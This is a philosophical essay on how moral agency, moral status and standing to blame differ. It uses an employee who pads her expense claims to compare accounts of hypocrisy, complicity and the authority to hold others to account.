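# Moral agency and the standing to call others to account

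## What separates moral agency, moral status and standing to blame?

Moral agency is the capacity to recognise moral reasons, act on them and answer for what one does. A being has moral status if others owe it moral consideration for its own sake. A person has standing to blame if he or she is eligible to blame a wrongdoer for a particular wrong, or to call the wrongdoer to account for it. Nearly every adult has agency and status all the time, but standing seems to vary from one dispute to the next. Philosophers disagree about what it depends on.

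To blame a person, in the sense used here, is to hold a wrong against them, which is more than naming them as a cause. When people say a hurricane is to blame for a wrecked harbour, they mean only that it caused the damage. A person who voices blame usually wants an answer, an apology or some repair. Philosophers disagree about whether blame is at its core a judgment, an emotion, a desire or a kind of protest, but questions about standing arise on all of these accounts.

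Suppose that Ana, who works for a private firm, pads her expense claims by entering taxi rides she never took and rounding up her restaurant bills. Four people find out and reproach her: a colleague whose own claims are honest, a colleague who pads his, the manager who told her to pad hers, and a stranger who overhears her on the phone and tells her that she ought to be ashamed. All four judge correctly, because padding the claims was wrong, Ana did it, and she could have refused the manager without serious consequences. Yet few people would expect her to take the four reproaches in the same way.

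### Agents and patients

*Social Constraints on Moral Address* (Carbonell, 2019) sets out a standard view on which a moral agent is anyone who has the capacity to be morally responsible, or whom others may legitimately hold responsible. Most philosophers think this requires the ability to understand, apply and respond to moral reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) lists reflection, deliberation, decision-making and self-determination among the capacities that anyone open to blame must have. A mosquito has none of these, so it is not open to blame even if it causes an illness. Young children and psychopaths are much harder to classify, because they can act in ways that look cruel while lacking some of the understanding that blame presupposes. Carbonell tentatively concludes that moral agency comes in degrees, though she adds that this is not yet the consensus.

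Moral agency is defined as a capacity, however well or badly a person uses it. Ana and the manager are both moral agents. If Ana could not tell a false claim from a true one, the firm's accounts would still have a problem, but nobody would be to blame for it.

Moral status concerns how others should treat a being. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a being as having moral status if and only if it matters morally, at least a little, for its own sake. Kant held that people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might lead them to mistreat other human beings. That may be a good reason to be kind to a dog, but it is based on the interests of humans, so it does not establish that the dog has moral status. Someone who thinks the dog's pain counts against kicking it, whatever the effect on anyone else, does credit the dog with moral status.

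Moral status is also distinct from the duties that particular relationships create. A father has at least two reasons not to kill his child. The first comes from the child's moral status and applies to every moral agent. The second comes from his being the child's father, so a stranger lacks it, although the child's status is the same whoever the agent is.

Philosophers call a being with moral status a moral patient. They usually count every moral agent as a patient too, but some patients are not agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* points out that the beings who can recognise moral claims are not the same group as the beings who can suffer moral wrongs. Babies are the clearest example. They cannot recognise moral reasons, yet most people believe that killing a baby wrongs it as seriously as killing an adult wrongs the adult.

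### Resentment and the moral community

Much of the current discussion of blame goes back to *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson's (1962) lecture on free will. Philosophers had long argued over whether people could still hold one another responsible if determinism were true. Determinism is, roughly, the thesis that earlier causes fix everything anyone does. Strawson said he did not know what the thesis was, and proposed to look first at what people feel when others treat them well or badly.

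His example is a trodden hand. If someone steps on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt just as much as if he steps on it out of contempt. Only in the second case am I likely to resent it. Resentment responds to the ill will or indifference that an action displays, over and above the damage. Strawson called attitudes of this kind reactive attitudes, and he counted gratitude and forgiveness among them. Three matter most for blame:

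- Resentment is a person's reaction to ill will or disregard towards himself or herself.
- Indignation is the corresponding reaction on behalf of somebody else. Carbonell's illustration is a driver who cuts in: I resent it if he does it to me, and I am indignant if he does it to the old lady in front.
- Guilt is the reaction of someone who finds that he or she has failed to show others the regard they were due.

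Resentment, indignation and guilt all rest on a demand that people show one another a reasonable degree of goodwill. For Strawson, "the making of the demand is the proneness to such attitudes", not a further belief behind them. If the firm pays for Ana's taxis out of a travel budget that her honest colleague shares, the colleague may well resent what she did. The stranger has lost nothing and can at most be indignant. Ana will feel guilty if she comes to see that she did wrong.

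Strawson then asked what makes such attitudes lapse, and he distinguished two kinds of plea. Some concern the act, such as "He didn't mean to" or "He was pushed". They remove resentment over this injury without changing how the agent is regarded in general. Others concern the agent, for example that he is only a child or that he lives in a world of delusion. These tend to suspend the whole range of reactive attitudes and replace them with what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which one sees the other person as somebody to manage, treat, train or perhaps avoid. Strawson observed that one can fight such a person but cannot quarrel with him. To the extent that people see someone this way, they do not see him as a member of the moral community.

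Strawson thought that when we resent or condemn someone, we treat them as a member of that community rather than expelling them from it. Indignation leads us to withdraw some goodwill, but we do so because we still regard the offender as a member, "only as one who has offended against its demands". Ana's four critics all treat her as a member. If they thought she was deluded, they would instead call her family or ask the accounts department to check her forms.

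"Moral community" has a broad and a narrow sense. Carbonell adopts the broad sense, which includes all beings who morally affect others or are morally affected by them. In terms of moral status, it includes everyone to whom agents owe consideration. Babies belong to it, and she leaves open whether some animals, or even insects and plants, do too. In the narrow sense, the community includes only those who can hold one another to account. Carbonell describes this as a club of moral agents, an image she borrows from the philosopher David Shoemaker. Some writers restrict membership further, treating moral agency as necessary but not sufficient.

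Strawson's remarks about exclusion make sense only if the moral community is understood narrowly, as the people on whom others can place moral demands. A person with severe delusions falls outside it, but it would still be wrong to rob him, and onlookers could be indignant on his behalf if someone did. So the demand for goodwill protects more people than are required to meet it.

Philosophers have mostly asked who is a fit target for blame. Carbonell objects that this covers only half of the practice. If some people are answerable, others must hold them to account, and she regards this as just as typical an activity of moral agents. She imagines someone whom others constantly hold responsible for her failings but who can never hold anyone responsible for theirs. On the usual definition this person is fully a moral agent, yet her part in moral life would be strangely one-sided. Strawson offers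 some support when he describes young children as gradually becoming capable both of holding the reactive attitudes and of being their objects. He seems to expect the two abilities to develop together.

Even so, being able to feel and express resentment is not enough to make someone eligible to reproach a particular person for a particular act. The colleague who pads his claims can resent Ana as strongly as anyone. Strawson's account of the attitudes themselves does not settle which member of the community may reproach which. Stephen Darwall tries to supply the missing authority with a theory on which moral agents can make demands of one another simply as members of the community.

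### Standing as eligibility

Philosophers took the term "standing" from the law, where a litigant must have standing before a court will hear the case. Radzik (2023), in *Standing and Accountability*, treats it as an eligibility requirement that determines who qualifies to blame, forgive or apologise. This is separate from how well they do it. The honest colleague may be eligible to reproach Ana and still do it badly, for instance by shouting at her in front of clients over one inflated taxi fare, which would be out of proportion to the offence.

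Radzik's definition deliberately leaves open what makes a person eligible, and whether eligibility is a right, a permission or some kind of authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on blame adopts the definition because it lets people with opposed theories disagree about the same thing. Under this definition, even several philosophers who call themselves sceptics about standing count as holding that everyone has it, including hypocrites and meddlers.

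Most writers do think that critics can lack it. *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter* (2025) takes up three conditions that philosophers widely recognise:

- **Business condition:** the wrong must be the critic's concern.
- **Non-hypocrisy condition:** the critic must not be guilty of a similar fault that he or she has left unrepaired.
- **Non-complicity condition:** the critic must not have taken part in the wrong he or she now blames.

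These conditions apply to a critic in relation to a particular wrong. *Subjunctive Hypocrisy* (Isserow 2022) notes that hardly anyone thinks a bad record removes all of a person's standing to blame others; it only limits which failings the person may blame them for. So the colleague who pads his claims may still have standing to blame Ana for bullying a trainee. A full statement about standing therefore has to mention a critic, a wrongdoer and a wrong, unlike agency and status, which are properties of a single being.

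Philosophers use "moral standing" in at least three senses. Many use it for what others call moral status, and the 2013 edition of *The Grounds of Moral Status* says that the two terms typically have the same meaning. In the literature on blame, it usually means standing to blame. Fritz and Miller, in *A Deeper Understanding of Moral Standing*, give the example of Tom Buchanan in *The Great Gatsby*, who berates Gatsby for an affair with his wife while carrying on an affair of his own. Tom lacks the moral standing to blame Gatsby for infidelity, but he still has moral standing in the first sense, since it would be wrong to run him over. Michael Zimmerman uses the phrase for a person's moral record when he writes that to blame someone is to judge that their moral standing has gone down.

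All these uses could turn up in one conversation about Ana. Someone could say that her moral standing is as high as anyone's, because others may not mistreat her. They could also say that it has fallen because she has cheated, or that she has none because she is in no position to lecture the next person who pads a claim. Each remark is defensible, and they don't contradict each other because they use "moral standing" in different senses. It is safer to use "moral status" for what others owe her and keep "standing" for her eligibility to blame.

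### Three questions about four critics

We can ask separately whether each of Ana's critics is a moral agent, has moral status, and has standing to blame her for the padding. The last column below gives the verdicts that the three usual conditions suggest.

| Critic | Moral agent? | Moral status? | Judges the wrong correctly? | Standing to blame Ana for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest colleague | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
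| Colleague who pads his own claims | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: hypocrisy |
| Manager who told her to do it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: complicity |
| Passing stranger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not: none of the stranger's business |

The four critics differ only in the last column, which covers standing. If those verdicts about standing are even roughly right, then agency, status and a correct judgment are not enough for standing, because all four critics have all three. Someone who thinks that everyone has standing will reject the verdicts, and will need another explanation for why the manager's reproach is so much harder to take than the honest colleague's.

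The table is consistent with agency mattering a great deal to standing. Agency might be necessary for standing, or it might give every moral agent standing by default, which they can then lose through hypocrisy or complicity. If the second is right, the manager had standing to reproach Ana but lost it when she told Ana to pad the claims. Moral status seems less likely to be what gives someone standing, since a baby has it and can't blame anyone, but it too might be necessary.

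Comparing the critics suggests that standing may also depend on their own conduct and their relationship to Ana. The two colleagues have the same relationship to her but have behaved differently. The stranger may have the cleanest record of the four but has no connection to her or the firm. The manager's job includes supervising Ana's claims, which ought to make the padding her business more than anyone's, but her conduct counts against her because she suggested it.

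Suppose instead that the honest colleague is a junior clerk whom nobody in the office takes seriously. When she speaks up, Ana laughs and the others assume she is jealous. She meets all three conditions. Carbonell would say that she has standing which others fail to recognise, but someone who thinks standing exists only where a community grants it would have to say that she has none. The question is whether standing to call others to account follows from moral agency, moral status, the critic's own conduct, their relationship to the people involved, or other people's willingness to recognise it.

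## Can a correct criticism be dismissed because of who makes it?

The colleague who pads his own claims is right that Ana cheated. If she replies "Who are you to talk?", she doesn't deny it or say anything about the taxis. Whether her reply is fair depends partly on how he was correcting her, because people ask far more of a wrongdoer in some kinds of correction than in others.

### Telling, advising, blaming, stopping

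The table lists seven things a critic might do about Ana's padding. The verdicts in the last column are rough, and philosophers would dispute several of them.

| Kind of correction | What it might look like with Ana | Does the critic need standing? |
|---|---|---|
| Stating that the act is wrong | "You never took those taxis, so the claim is false." | No, though saying it may be rude |
| Advising | "I would withdraw it before the end of the month." | Not for the advice to be worth heeding |
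| Warning | "Accounts have started checking taxi receipts." | No, unless the warning is really a threat |
| Demanding an answer | "Explain to me why you did this." | Yes |
| Blaming | An indignant reproach that calls for remorse | Yes, on most views |
| Punishing | Docking her pay | Yes, and usually a particular role |
| Physically stopping the act | Taking the form out of her hand | Usually, but not to prevent serious harm |

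*Understanding Standing* (Herstein, 2017) offers a way to explain these differences by separating reasons that a speaker merely points out from reasons that exist only because somebody spoke. When an audience shouts "Bravo!", the performer learns that people are enjoying the recital, and their enjoyment is a reason to play on whether or not anyone shouts. "Encore!" is a request, and the request itself gives the performer a further reason to play on. Herstein calls speech acts that create reasons in this way directives, and he includes commands, demands, requests and blame among them. Advice is not a directive, because an adviser only points out reasons that the other person already has.

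This is why so little is required of the critic in the top rows of the table. If an expense claim is false, that is a reason to withdraw it, whether an honest person or a thief points it out. The news that the accounts department is checking receipts is also a reason to withdraw it, whoever passes it on.

People can intrude even when they only speak the truth. *The Procedural Nature of Moral Standing* (Herstein and Malcai, 2025) lists advising among the things one may lack standing to do, alongside complaining, criticising, praising and commanding. In an example from Herstein's earlier paper, a boy is picking on another child in a park, and a troubled stranger lifts him and sets him down a few feet away, shames him, lectures him about right and wrong, or orders him to stop. Herstein thinks the boy could fairly answer "You're not my father" in each case. The boy's parents could also object,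 even if they agree that somebody should have done exactly what the stranger did.

It does not follow that the boy may go on believing that bullying is fine. Herstein says little about deflecting reasons for belief, though he expects his analysis to apply to them too. That seems doubtful for plain statements of fact. The evidence against Ana's claim is no weaker because the person presenting it also cheats, unless his cheating makes him an unreliable witness. Others may be foolish to ignore information even when the person offering it lacks the standing to do so.

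The standing to punish usually depends on a person's role. In an example from Herstein and Malcai, someone "grounds" a friend's misbehaving child, and the father objects although he thinks the child deserved it. Physical intervention depends on a role only in some cases. Herstein's boy is only being annoying, but if he were about to push the other child off a high wall, hardly anyone would ask what entitled the stranger to grab him, because the child's safety would be reason enough. Grabbing him also requires no response from him, and it would work just as well on a toddler or a sleepwalker.

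Blame is the hard case because most philosophers think it involves more than judging that someone did wrong. It would be odd to require standing for the judgment alone, since nobody needs standing to notice something. On this view, as the legal philosopher John Gardner describes it, blaming someone takes optional further steps beyond judging them blameworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a conspirator who judges his partner blameworthy for a crime without blaming him, and instead admires how skilfully he carried it out. Brink and Nelkin (2024) also separate blameworthiness from blame, since a person may deserve blame even when blaming her would be inappropriate, for instance because it would do more harm than good or because the critic is guilty of the same thing.

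Standing may also depend on the kind of blame. Snedegar, in *Explaining Loss of Standing to Blame*, confines his account to hostile blame, which involves resentment or indignation. He thinks people who lose standing for hostile blame typically keep it for gentler criticism, which may still be quite sharp. Reis-Dennis (2025), in *Blame's Topography*, goes further and considers each blaming emotion separately. He imagines newlyweds who have divided up their thank-you notes. The husband puts off his half for months and feels dreadful about it, then discovers that his wife has not started hers either. The husband can properly think that they both behaved badly and wish she had done better. He cannot properly look down on her with indignation, because he is no higher than she is, or resent her for raising herself above him, because she has not done so.

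The colleague who also pads his claims may already have whatever standing he needs to tell Ana, "We both know these claims are false, and we should stop." The dispute is about whether he also has the standing to blame her as the honest colleague would, with indignation and expecting her to answer to him.

### What can Ana set aside?

In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), an essay on who may condemn terrorists, G. A. Cohen holds that a criticism can be sound even if the critic is badly placed to make it. Philip Yaure's *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter* quotes Cohen's remark that a good challenge to someone's standing "achieves its effect without confronting the content of her critic's judgment". Yaure compares blame with a trial. The accuracy of the blame corresponds to the verdict, its proportionality to the sentence, and the critic's standing to the court's jurisdiction. A court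 may lack jurisdiction over a defendant who is plainly guilty.

The philosopher Macalester Bell, who rejects this view, calls it the standard account. On the strict version, blame is appropriate only if the blamer has standing. This raises the question of what Ana may ignore if what the colleague says is true.

Herstein's answer uses the idea of a directive-reason, which is a reason to do something because somebody directed one to do it. Suppose the honest colleague demands that Ana withdraw the claim, and she withdraws it because she fears an audit. In Herstein's terms, she conforms with his demand without complying with it, because the demand was not her reason for acting. When a critic lacks standing, the wrongdoer may deflect the directive-reason, that is, put it aside without considering its merits. Ana must still take account of every other reason to withdraw the claim, including that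 it is false and that her colleagues may go short because of it.

Herstein illustrates this with two Roman emperors. Caligula, whose own reign was bloody, demands that Nero govern better. Nero may dismiss the demand, although he would have had to consider the same demand from his tutor Seneca. Nero's cruelty is a reason for him to change no matter who makes the demand. Herstein notes that people often abuse the practice by using a charge of hypocrisy to dismiss all the reasons, including those that never depended on the critic.

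Herstein argues that Caligula's demand still has some force, unlike an order from someone who turns out not to be an officer. His main argument starts from the fact that people can choose to overlook a critic's lack of standing. He imagines twin daughters whose parents both smoke. The parents beg one of the twins not to start. Both twins know that smoking would distress their parents, but they enjoy the idea of smoking and value their independence, and the distress alone is not quite enough to outweigh this. The parents' plea tips the balance for the daughter who received it. Herstein thinks she could sensibly disregard their hypocrisy and refrain because they asked her to. If a hypocritical plea had no force at all, she would be inventing that reason.

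A critic could say that the hearer gives a hypocrite's plea its force by deciding to overlook the hypocrisy. Herstein replies that this reverses the order, since people often overlook a parent's or friend's hypocrisy because they already feel the weight of the request. That seems right for parents and friends, but less obviously so for blame between near strangers, who may have no prior bond to give the demand weight.

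Herstein and Malcai develop the same view using an idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who distinguished ordinary reasons for and against an act from rules about which reasons one may disregard. If a friend who has always found excuses not to drive you anywhere asks for a lift to the airport, you may disregard her request when deciding what to do. Herstein and Malcai call this an exclusionary permission and compare it to a rule that allows a court to exclude illegally obtained evidence. Such a rule affects what the judge considers but is not itself a reason for or against conviction. Likewise, the friend's record is not a reason against driving her, and you may still have to do so if she is in difficulty.

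The alternative is that her bad record is one more consideration to weigh against her request. They argue that this misdescribes how people think. Someone who notices the hypocrisy usually feels free to ignore the request without weighing anything. And if her hypocrisy were a reason against driving her, he would do something at least slightly wrong by deciding to drive her anyway, but he doesn't.

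Herstein thinks that intervening without standing normally wrongs the person addressed. His evidence is that people apologise before they do it, with phrases such as "I know it's none of my business". On this account, the critic can still blame Ana, but he cannot insist that she take his blame into account.

### Accepting, rejecting and dismissing blame

James Edwards, another defender of standing, focuses on the reply a critic seeks. Yaure cites him as analysing standing as a normative power to hold someone responsible. A normative power is an ability to change people's duties or permissions by communicating that one is doing so; promising and consenting are the usual examples. According to Snedegar's *Dismissing Blame* (2024), Edwards thinks that someone who accuses another of wrongdoing demands a reply that addresses the accusation on its merits, by admitting or denying it. Dismissing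 the blame means refusing such a reply and implying that one does not owe it to this accuser.

If standing is itself the power, the padding colleague's accusation creates no duty for Ana to answer. Herstein and Malcai would say that it does give her a reason to answer, but one she may disregard. On either view, she may decline to explain herself. If she explains herself anyway, Herstein and Malcai would say she is responding to a reason he gave her, whereas on the power view she would be doing him a courtesy.

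Snedegar distinguishes three replies to blame. A person accepts blame if she agrees that she is blameworthy and responds accordingly, usually with remorse and some attempt at repair. She rejects it if she denies that she is blameworthy. If Ana had really taken the taxis, she would reject the blame by producing the receipts. A person dismisses blame if she refuses to engage with the blamer. She can do this while admitting the wrong: "Yes, I shouldn't have claimed for them, but who are you to tell me?"

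His analogy is a cleaner in a grocery store. The manager mistakes the cleaner for a shelf stocker and tells him to stock the shelves. The cleaner rejects this demand by explaining that it is not his job. Then a cashier orders him to clean the floors. That is his job, and the floors may be filthy, but he can dismiss the order because the cashier is not his boss.

Snedegar thinks Herstein has misidentified what people dismiss. Suppose the honest colleague blames Ana when she is already walking to the accounts office to pay the money back. She says, "I know, I feel terrible. I'm on my way there now." The blame played no part in her decision, yet she has not dismissed it. If she says the same thing to the padding colleague but adds "and certainly not because *you* told me to", she has dismissed it. In both cases she repays the money for the ordinary moral reasons, so dismissing blame cannot simply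 mean not treating it as a reason to repay.

Snedegar points out that requests behave differently. If you were undecided about giving me a lift, my asking might properly settle it, but it is hard to think of a case in which a third party's blame should settle whether someone feels guilty. This seems a good objection to Herstein on repayment and guilt. It does not affect his more general claim that a hearer may set aside what the speaker adds without having to deny what the speaker points out.

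On Snedegar's account, Ana expresses remorse to the honest colleague but withholds it from the other one. Hostile blamers demand this expression even when they are not the victims and nobody owes them an apology. Expressing remorse takes more than reporting that one feels bad. People show it with a lowered gaze or in the way they say sorry, which makes them vulnerable to the person watching. Ana can apologise to everyone who shares the travel budget and still refuse to show remorse in front of a man who steals from it every month.

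The account fits face-to-face quarrels well. It fits less well when people keep their blame to themselves or direct it at the dead, because the person blamed cannot respond with remorse. Snedegar answers that people can make demands they know nobody will meet. That is possible, but "making a demand" is a strained description of someone who privately disapproves of a neighbour and never intends to mention it.

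Radzik defines standing as eligibility but leaves open what ineligibility involves, which these theories each explain differently. An ineligible critic might lack a power, issue directives that others may ignore, or have no claim on anyone's remorse. Because her definition fits all three accounts, it does not settle what Ana may do when such a critic speaks up.

### Bell, King and Dover

Bell accepts that meddlers and hypocrites show moral faults when they blame, but she denies that these faults always make the blame inappropriate. Yaure illustrates her point with a friend who scolds him for giving up an exercise routine. The friend may be overbearing, but she speaks because she cares about his health, and her reproach may be entirely appropriate. Similarly, the padding colleague in Ana's office may be a hypocrite, but it may still be good that somebody stood up for honest accounts.

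She also asks defenders to explain why hypocrisy disqualifies the blamer when other faults, such as harshness, do not. Someone who is blamed too harshly, pettily or at a bad time can complain about the tone or the moment, but doesn't seem entitled to dismiss the blame. Defenders therefore have to do more than observe that hypocrisy is a fault. As Snedegar acknowledges, Fritz and Miller make the same demand of anyone who appeals to faults.

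Matt King doubts the common idea that standing is a right to blame, arguing that no good account of such a right is available. According to Snedegar, part of his case is that lacking a claim against others does not make an act impermissible. I have no claim on a stranger to tell me the time, but I do nothing wrong by asking. King accepts that hypocrites often should not blame, and explains this by what he calls norms of priority. As Reis-Dennis reports, the hypocrite attends to other people's faults when he should attend to his own. In Yaure's example, a friend who is always late blames you for being late to coffee. By retorting, you direct her attention to her own habit, which matters more than your one lapse.

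King's argument works against those who say that a hypocrite has no right to speak, but Snedegar notices that it does not rule out another position. King does not explicitly deny that a blamer normally has a claim to some response, or that the blamer can lose it. A defender can therefore give up the idea that the padding colleague must keep quiet, and hold only that Ana need not answer him.

Daniela Dover denies that there is any general norm against criticising others for what one does oneself. She thinks that people who rightly object to such criticism are objecting either to the critic's conduct, such as weakness of will or self-indulgence, or to the criticism itself, which may be priggish, sexist or harsh. On this view, the padding colleague does wrong by padding, and may do wrong again by being sanctimonious with Ana, but the combination is not a further offence. Reis-Dennis agrees that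 no norm covers all such blame, but he thinks Dover underrates how often the combination itself is objectionable. An honest person might aptly look down on Ana with indignation, but the colleague's own padding makes the same indignation conceited in him.

### Yaure's two steps

Yaure's scepticism is more conciliatory, because he keeps all three conditions on standing. He explains them differently, arguing that standing is only evidence about whether blame is accurate and proportionate. He counts blame as accurate if it correctly identifies an act as wrong, picks out the person who did it, and holds her responsible only if she was. Blame is proportionate if it correctly identifies whom the wrong affected, demands amends that match the wrong's severity, and takes account of aggravating and mitigating circumstances.

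His argument has two steps, which he applies to each condition in turn. He begins by arguing that a breach of the condition gives us reason to doubt that the blame is accurate or proportionate:

- A man calls out from his porch that one of his married neighbours is at fault for not putting out the trash. "None of your business" is a fair answer partly because he doesn't know whose turn it was.
- A mother who took a year off university to travel berates her child for doing the same. Her record gives the child grounds to ask whether it was wrong at all.
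- A man who regularly berates waiters, and feels no remorse about it, is angry with a friend for a single outburst. He treats one lapse as worse than his own habit, so his anger is out of scale.
- A getaway driver condemns the bank robber who shot a teller. "You're in this just as deep as I am" corrects her attempt to leave herself out of it.

Yaure considers cases in which the blame is accurate and proportionate but the critic fails a condition for standing. In one, someone who has studied a foreign political party closely but has no stake in it publicly blames its leader for treating a member unfairly. In another, a careless driver, riding as a passenger, tells a friend off for taking a corner dangerously fast. In a third, a getaway driver blames the robber and admits her own part. Yaure has no clear sense that anything is wrong with the blame in these cases, and he cannot see what the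 critics would learn if somebody challenged their standing. He infers that the critic's standing has no importance of its own, though he says his argument strongly motivates this conclusion rather than proving it.

To test this on Ana's hypocritical colleague, we have to stipulate that his blame is accurate and proportionate. Accuracy is easy to stipulate, but proportionality is harder because Yaure treats it as largely a matter of consistency, so that a blamer must take worse wrongs more seriously than lesser ones. If the colleague pads more than Ana does and feels no remorse, he cannot consistently demand remorse from her, however measured his words are, so his hypocrisy makes the blame disproportionate by definition.

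So we should suppose he is consistent. He thinks his own claims are worse than Ana's, feels guilty about them, and tells her so, but he still files another false claim every month. He fails the non-hypocrisy condition because he has made no adequate effort to correct the fault. But his blame is now accurate and proportionate. If he says quietly that they both need to stop, Yaure's verdict looks right, and Ana would be avoiding the point if she replied "Who are you to talk?"

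Suppose, however, that he is indignant and wants to see her contrite. Snedegar discusses a similar case in which a colleague who gave in to the temptation to lie yesterday, and feels guilty about it, indignantly blames you for telling the same lie today. Snedegar judges that you may dismiss this blame, although you could not dismiss it from someone more honest. Fritz and Miller disagree, since a blamer who also blames himself is not making an exception of himself. Snedegar concedes that direct intuitions about such people are weak, so the case alone does not refute Yaure.

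It does expose an assumption in Yaure's argument. He holds that people challenge blame to reach a shared understanding, and he asks what the colleague could still learn about the wrong. The colleague may well have nothing left to learn, because he and Ana already agree about all of it. But Ana still has to decide whether to show him her remorse, and she declines to by dismissing his blame. A dismissal can serve this purpose even if nobody learns anything from it.

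Yaure could reply that the demand for remorse is disproportionate. He says something like this about a bystander who demands an apology for an insult to somebody else, since the bystander is mistaken about who was wronged. That reply works less well here. Suppose the two men share the travel budget equally, and the honest colleague makes the same demand about the same claim in the same tone. If his demand is proportionate and the padding colleague's is not, the difference comes from their records, because Ana's act is the same in both cases. Yaure would then have made standing part of proportionality, and the facts about the blamer would matter as much as before.

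His positive suggestion still holds despite this. People often cannot agree on whether an act was wrong or how bad it was, and a critic's record may be easier to establish. Ana's office might argue for weeks about rounding up restaurant bills, and it would be relevant to learn that the person who calls it theft has always rounded up his own. Yaure also warns that people can become so absorbed in the critic's standing that they forget the original wrong. Herstein, on the other side of the debate, saw the same danger.

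### How much weight does standing carry?

Fritz and Miller defend standing, but in a passage that Yaure quotes, they say that a lack of standing weighs heavily against blaming someone without settling whether blame would be inappropriate. Bell's examples are then much weaker objections, because a friend's care or the need to defend honest accounts might outweigh the blamer's lack of standing.

Suppose that the colleague who pads his own claims is the only person who knows what Ana did, and that the accounts department is about to accuse a trainee of taking the money. On Fritz and Miller's view, his record still counts against his reproaching Ana, but the trainee's situation may outweigh it. He could probably help the trainee without reproaching anyone, though, by telling the accounts department which claims were false, and he needs no standing to do that. Many cases in which it seems vital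 for a hypocrite to speak up are like this one, because people need his information rather than his reproach.

Bell's demand for an explanation is harder to meet. Snedegar can at least say how harshness and hypocrisy differ in their effects. A harsh critic with a clean record may be owed remorse even though he should not shout for it, while a hypocrite is not owed remorse however he asks for it. This describes the difference Bell asked about but does not yet explain why a person should lose his claim to remorse because of his own wrongdoing, and defenders of standing disagree about the reason.

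The dispute matters most for a critic whose judgement is excellent. Suppose the colleague who pads his expenses used to audit them. He can quickly tell a mistake from a deception, and people who check his assessments find that he was right about both the wrong and its seriousness. For Cohen, this does not give the colleague standing to blame Ana, because the challenge to his standing never questioned his judgement. Herstein would add that Ana has every reason to believe what he tells her about her claims. She would be wise to consult him before she files her next claim, but she may still refuse to withdraw it just because he tells her to.

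Yaure has to give a different answer. If a critic's record is only evidence about his judgement, then better evidence can replace it, and the auditor's history of being right is better evidence. The more firmly Ana knows that he is accurate and proportionate, the less reason she has to ask about his own expense claims. But his skill with other people's expenses doesn't guarantee that he judges his own by the same standard. Bell could let Ana accept the auditor's reproach and also call him a hypocrite. King would have the auditor begin with his own expense claims, which need plenty of correction.

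## Does being a moral agent give one authority to call others to account?

If the colleague lost his standing to blame Ana when he padded his own claims, he must have had it before. The three usual conditions describe how a critic can lack standing, but they don't explain why a critic who meets them has it. The American philosopher Stephen Darwall offers the most ambitious explanation. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) and several papers, he argues that anyone who can respond to moral demands also has the authority to make them. If he is right, standing comes with moral agency, and nobody has to earn it or be given it by a community.

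### The trodden foot

Suppose a man is standing on your foot. Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, compares two ways of giving him a reason to move. One is to get him to see that you are in pain, and rely on his sympathy. He would then regard your pain as a bad thing that there is reason to stop, and that he happens to be well placed to stop. Anyone else who could stop it would have the same reason. You would not have to speak, since a whimper might be enough.

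Alternatively, you could demand that he move. You might do this as the person whose foot he is standing on, as a member of a moral community whose members demand that they not step on one another's feet, or as both. The man can accept your demand as a reason to move only if he accepts that you have the authority to make it. He must then also accept that you will have grounds for complaint if he stays.

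Darwall calls a reason of this sort second-personal because it depends on one person's authority to address a demand to another. Second-personal authority is the authority to address such a demand and hold the other person to it. Second-personal competence is the ability to understand such a demand, accept it as valid and hold oneself to it. An adviser only points out reasons, and so needs only what *The Impossibility of Hypocritical Advice* calls epistemic authority.

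Darwall also imagines a man who scrupulously avoids stepping on other people's feet. The man treats the rule against it as the weightiest of reasons, but he denies that he is accountable to anyone, even God, for following it. According to Darwall, he therefore cannot consistently believe that other people have a right to his restraint, or that he is morally obligated to show it. He treats the rule much as people treat the rules of logic. Reason requires everyone not to contradict themselves, but you normally have no standing to demand consistency from a stranger on a train. You may gain that standing if the two of you agree to work out a problem together.

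### The argument in steps

In outline, Darwall's argument for shared authority runs as follows:

1. If people are morally obligated to do something, they are accountable for doing it.
2. To hold people accountable, as we do when we blame them, is to address a demand to them, at least implicitly.
3. Anyone who addresses a demand as legitimate presupposes the authority to make it.
4. The speaker also presupposes that the addressee can accept the demand as valid and hold herself to it.
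5. To hold herself to the demand, the addressee must be able to make the same demand of herself.
6. So the authority behind the demand does not belong to the speaker alone. Everyone with second-personal competence shares it.

Darwall takes the first step from John Stuart Mill, among others. In *Bipolar Obligation*, Darwall (2013) holds that an act is wrong if and only if the agent would be blameworthy for doing it without an excuse. In support, he points out that there can be excellent moral reasons for an act that nobody is obliged to perform. Someone who declines to give a kidney to a stranger may be passing up the best thing she could do, but most people would not blame her. If "obligatory" just meant "supported by the strongest moral reasons", it would be contradictory to say that giving the kidney went beyond her duty.

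The second and third steps depend on a contrast between blame and contempt. You can despise someone without wanting anything from him, but when you blame him, you demand that he acknowledge something. Darwall says blame has "an implicit RSVP". Because you present the demand as legitimate, you cannot regard yourself as simply applying pressure.

To see why Darwall takes the fourth and fifth steps, suppose the honest colleague complains to Ana about the travel budget. She might listen politely, or put up with his anger as a consequence of being caught, without accepting his complaint. To accept it, she has to think that his resentment is warranted because she was culpable, and on Darwall's view she cannot think this without blaming herself. She then makes the same demand of herself that he made of her.

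### Whose complaint is it?

The honest colleague, who shares the travel budget, has a complaint against Ana that the stranger lacks. Darwall explains this difference by distinguishing individual authority from representative authority.

A person has individual authority when somebody owes them something. If you promise to help me move house, I can release you from the promise or insist that you keep it. If you break it, I can expect an apology, forgive you, or let the matter drop. My neighbours can do none of this on my behalf. Every member of the moral community has representative authority, which includes the authority to hold oneself accountable. It concerns the wrongness of an act rather than the injury to a particular person. Darwall compares the two with civil and criminal law. An injured person decides whether to sue, and others generally cannot sue for her against her wishes. But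 she does not decide whether the state will prosecute, even if she was the victim.

So the honest colleague can forgive Ana for what she did to him, and the stranger cannot. But both have representative authority, which seems to make Ana's cheating the stranger's business. Darwall partly avoids this result in a note, where he says that victims arguably have standing to express their resentment even if other people have no standing to express their blame. The stranger might therefore be entitled to blame Ana but not to tell her so. This fits the ordinary verdict, but it also means that agency alone may not entitle people to speak up, and that entitlement is a large part of what we want standing to provide.

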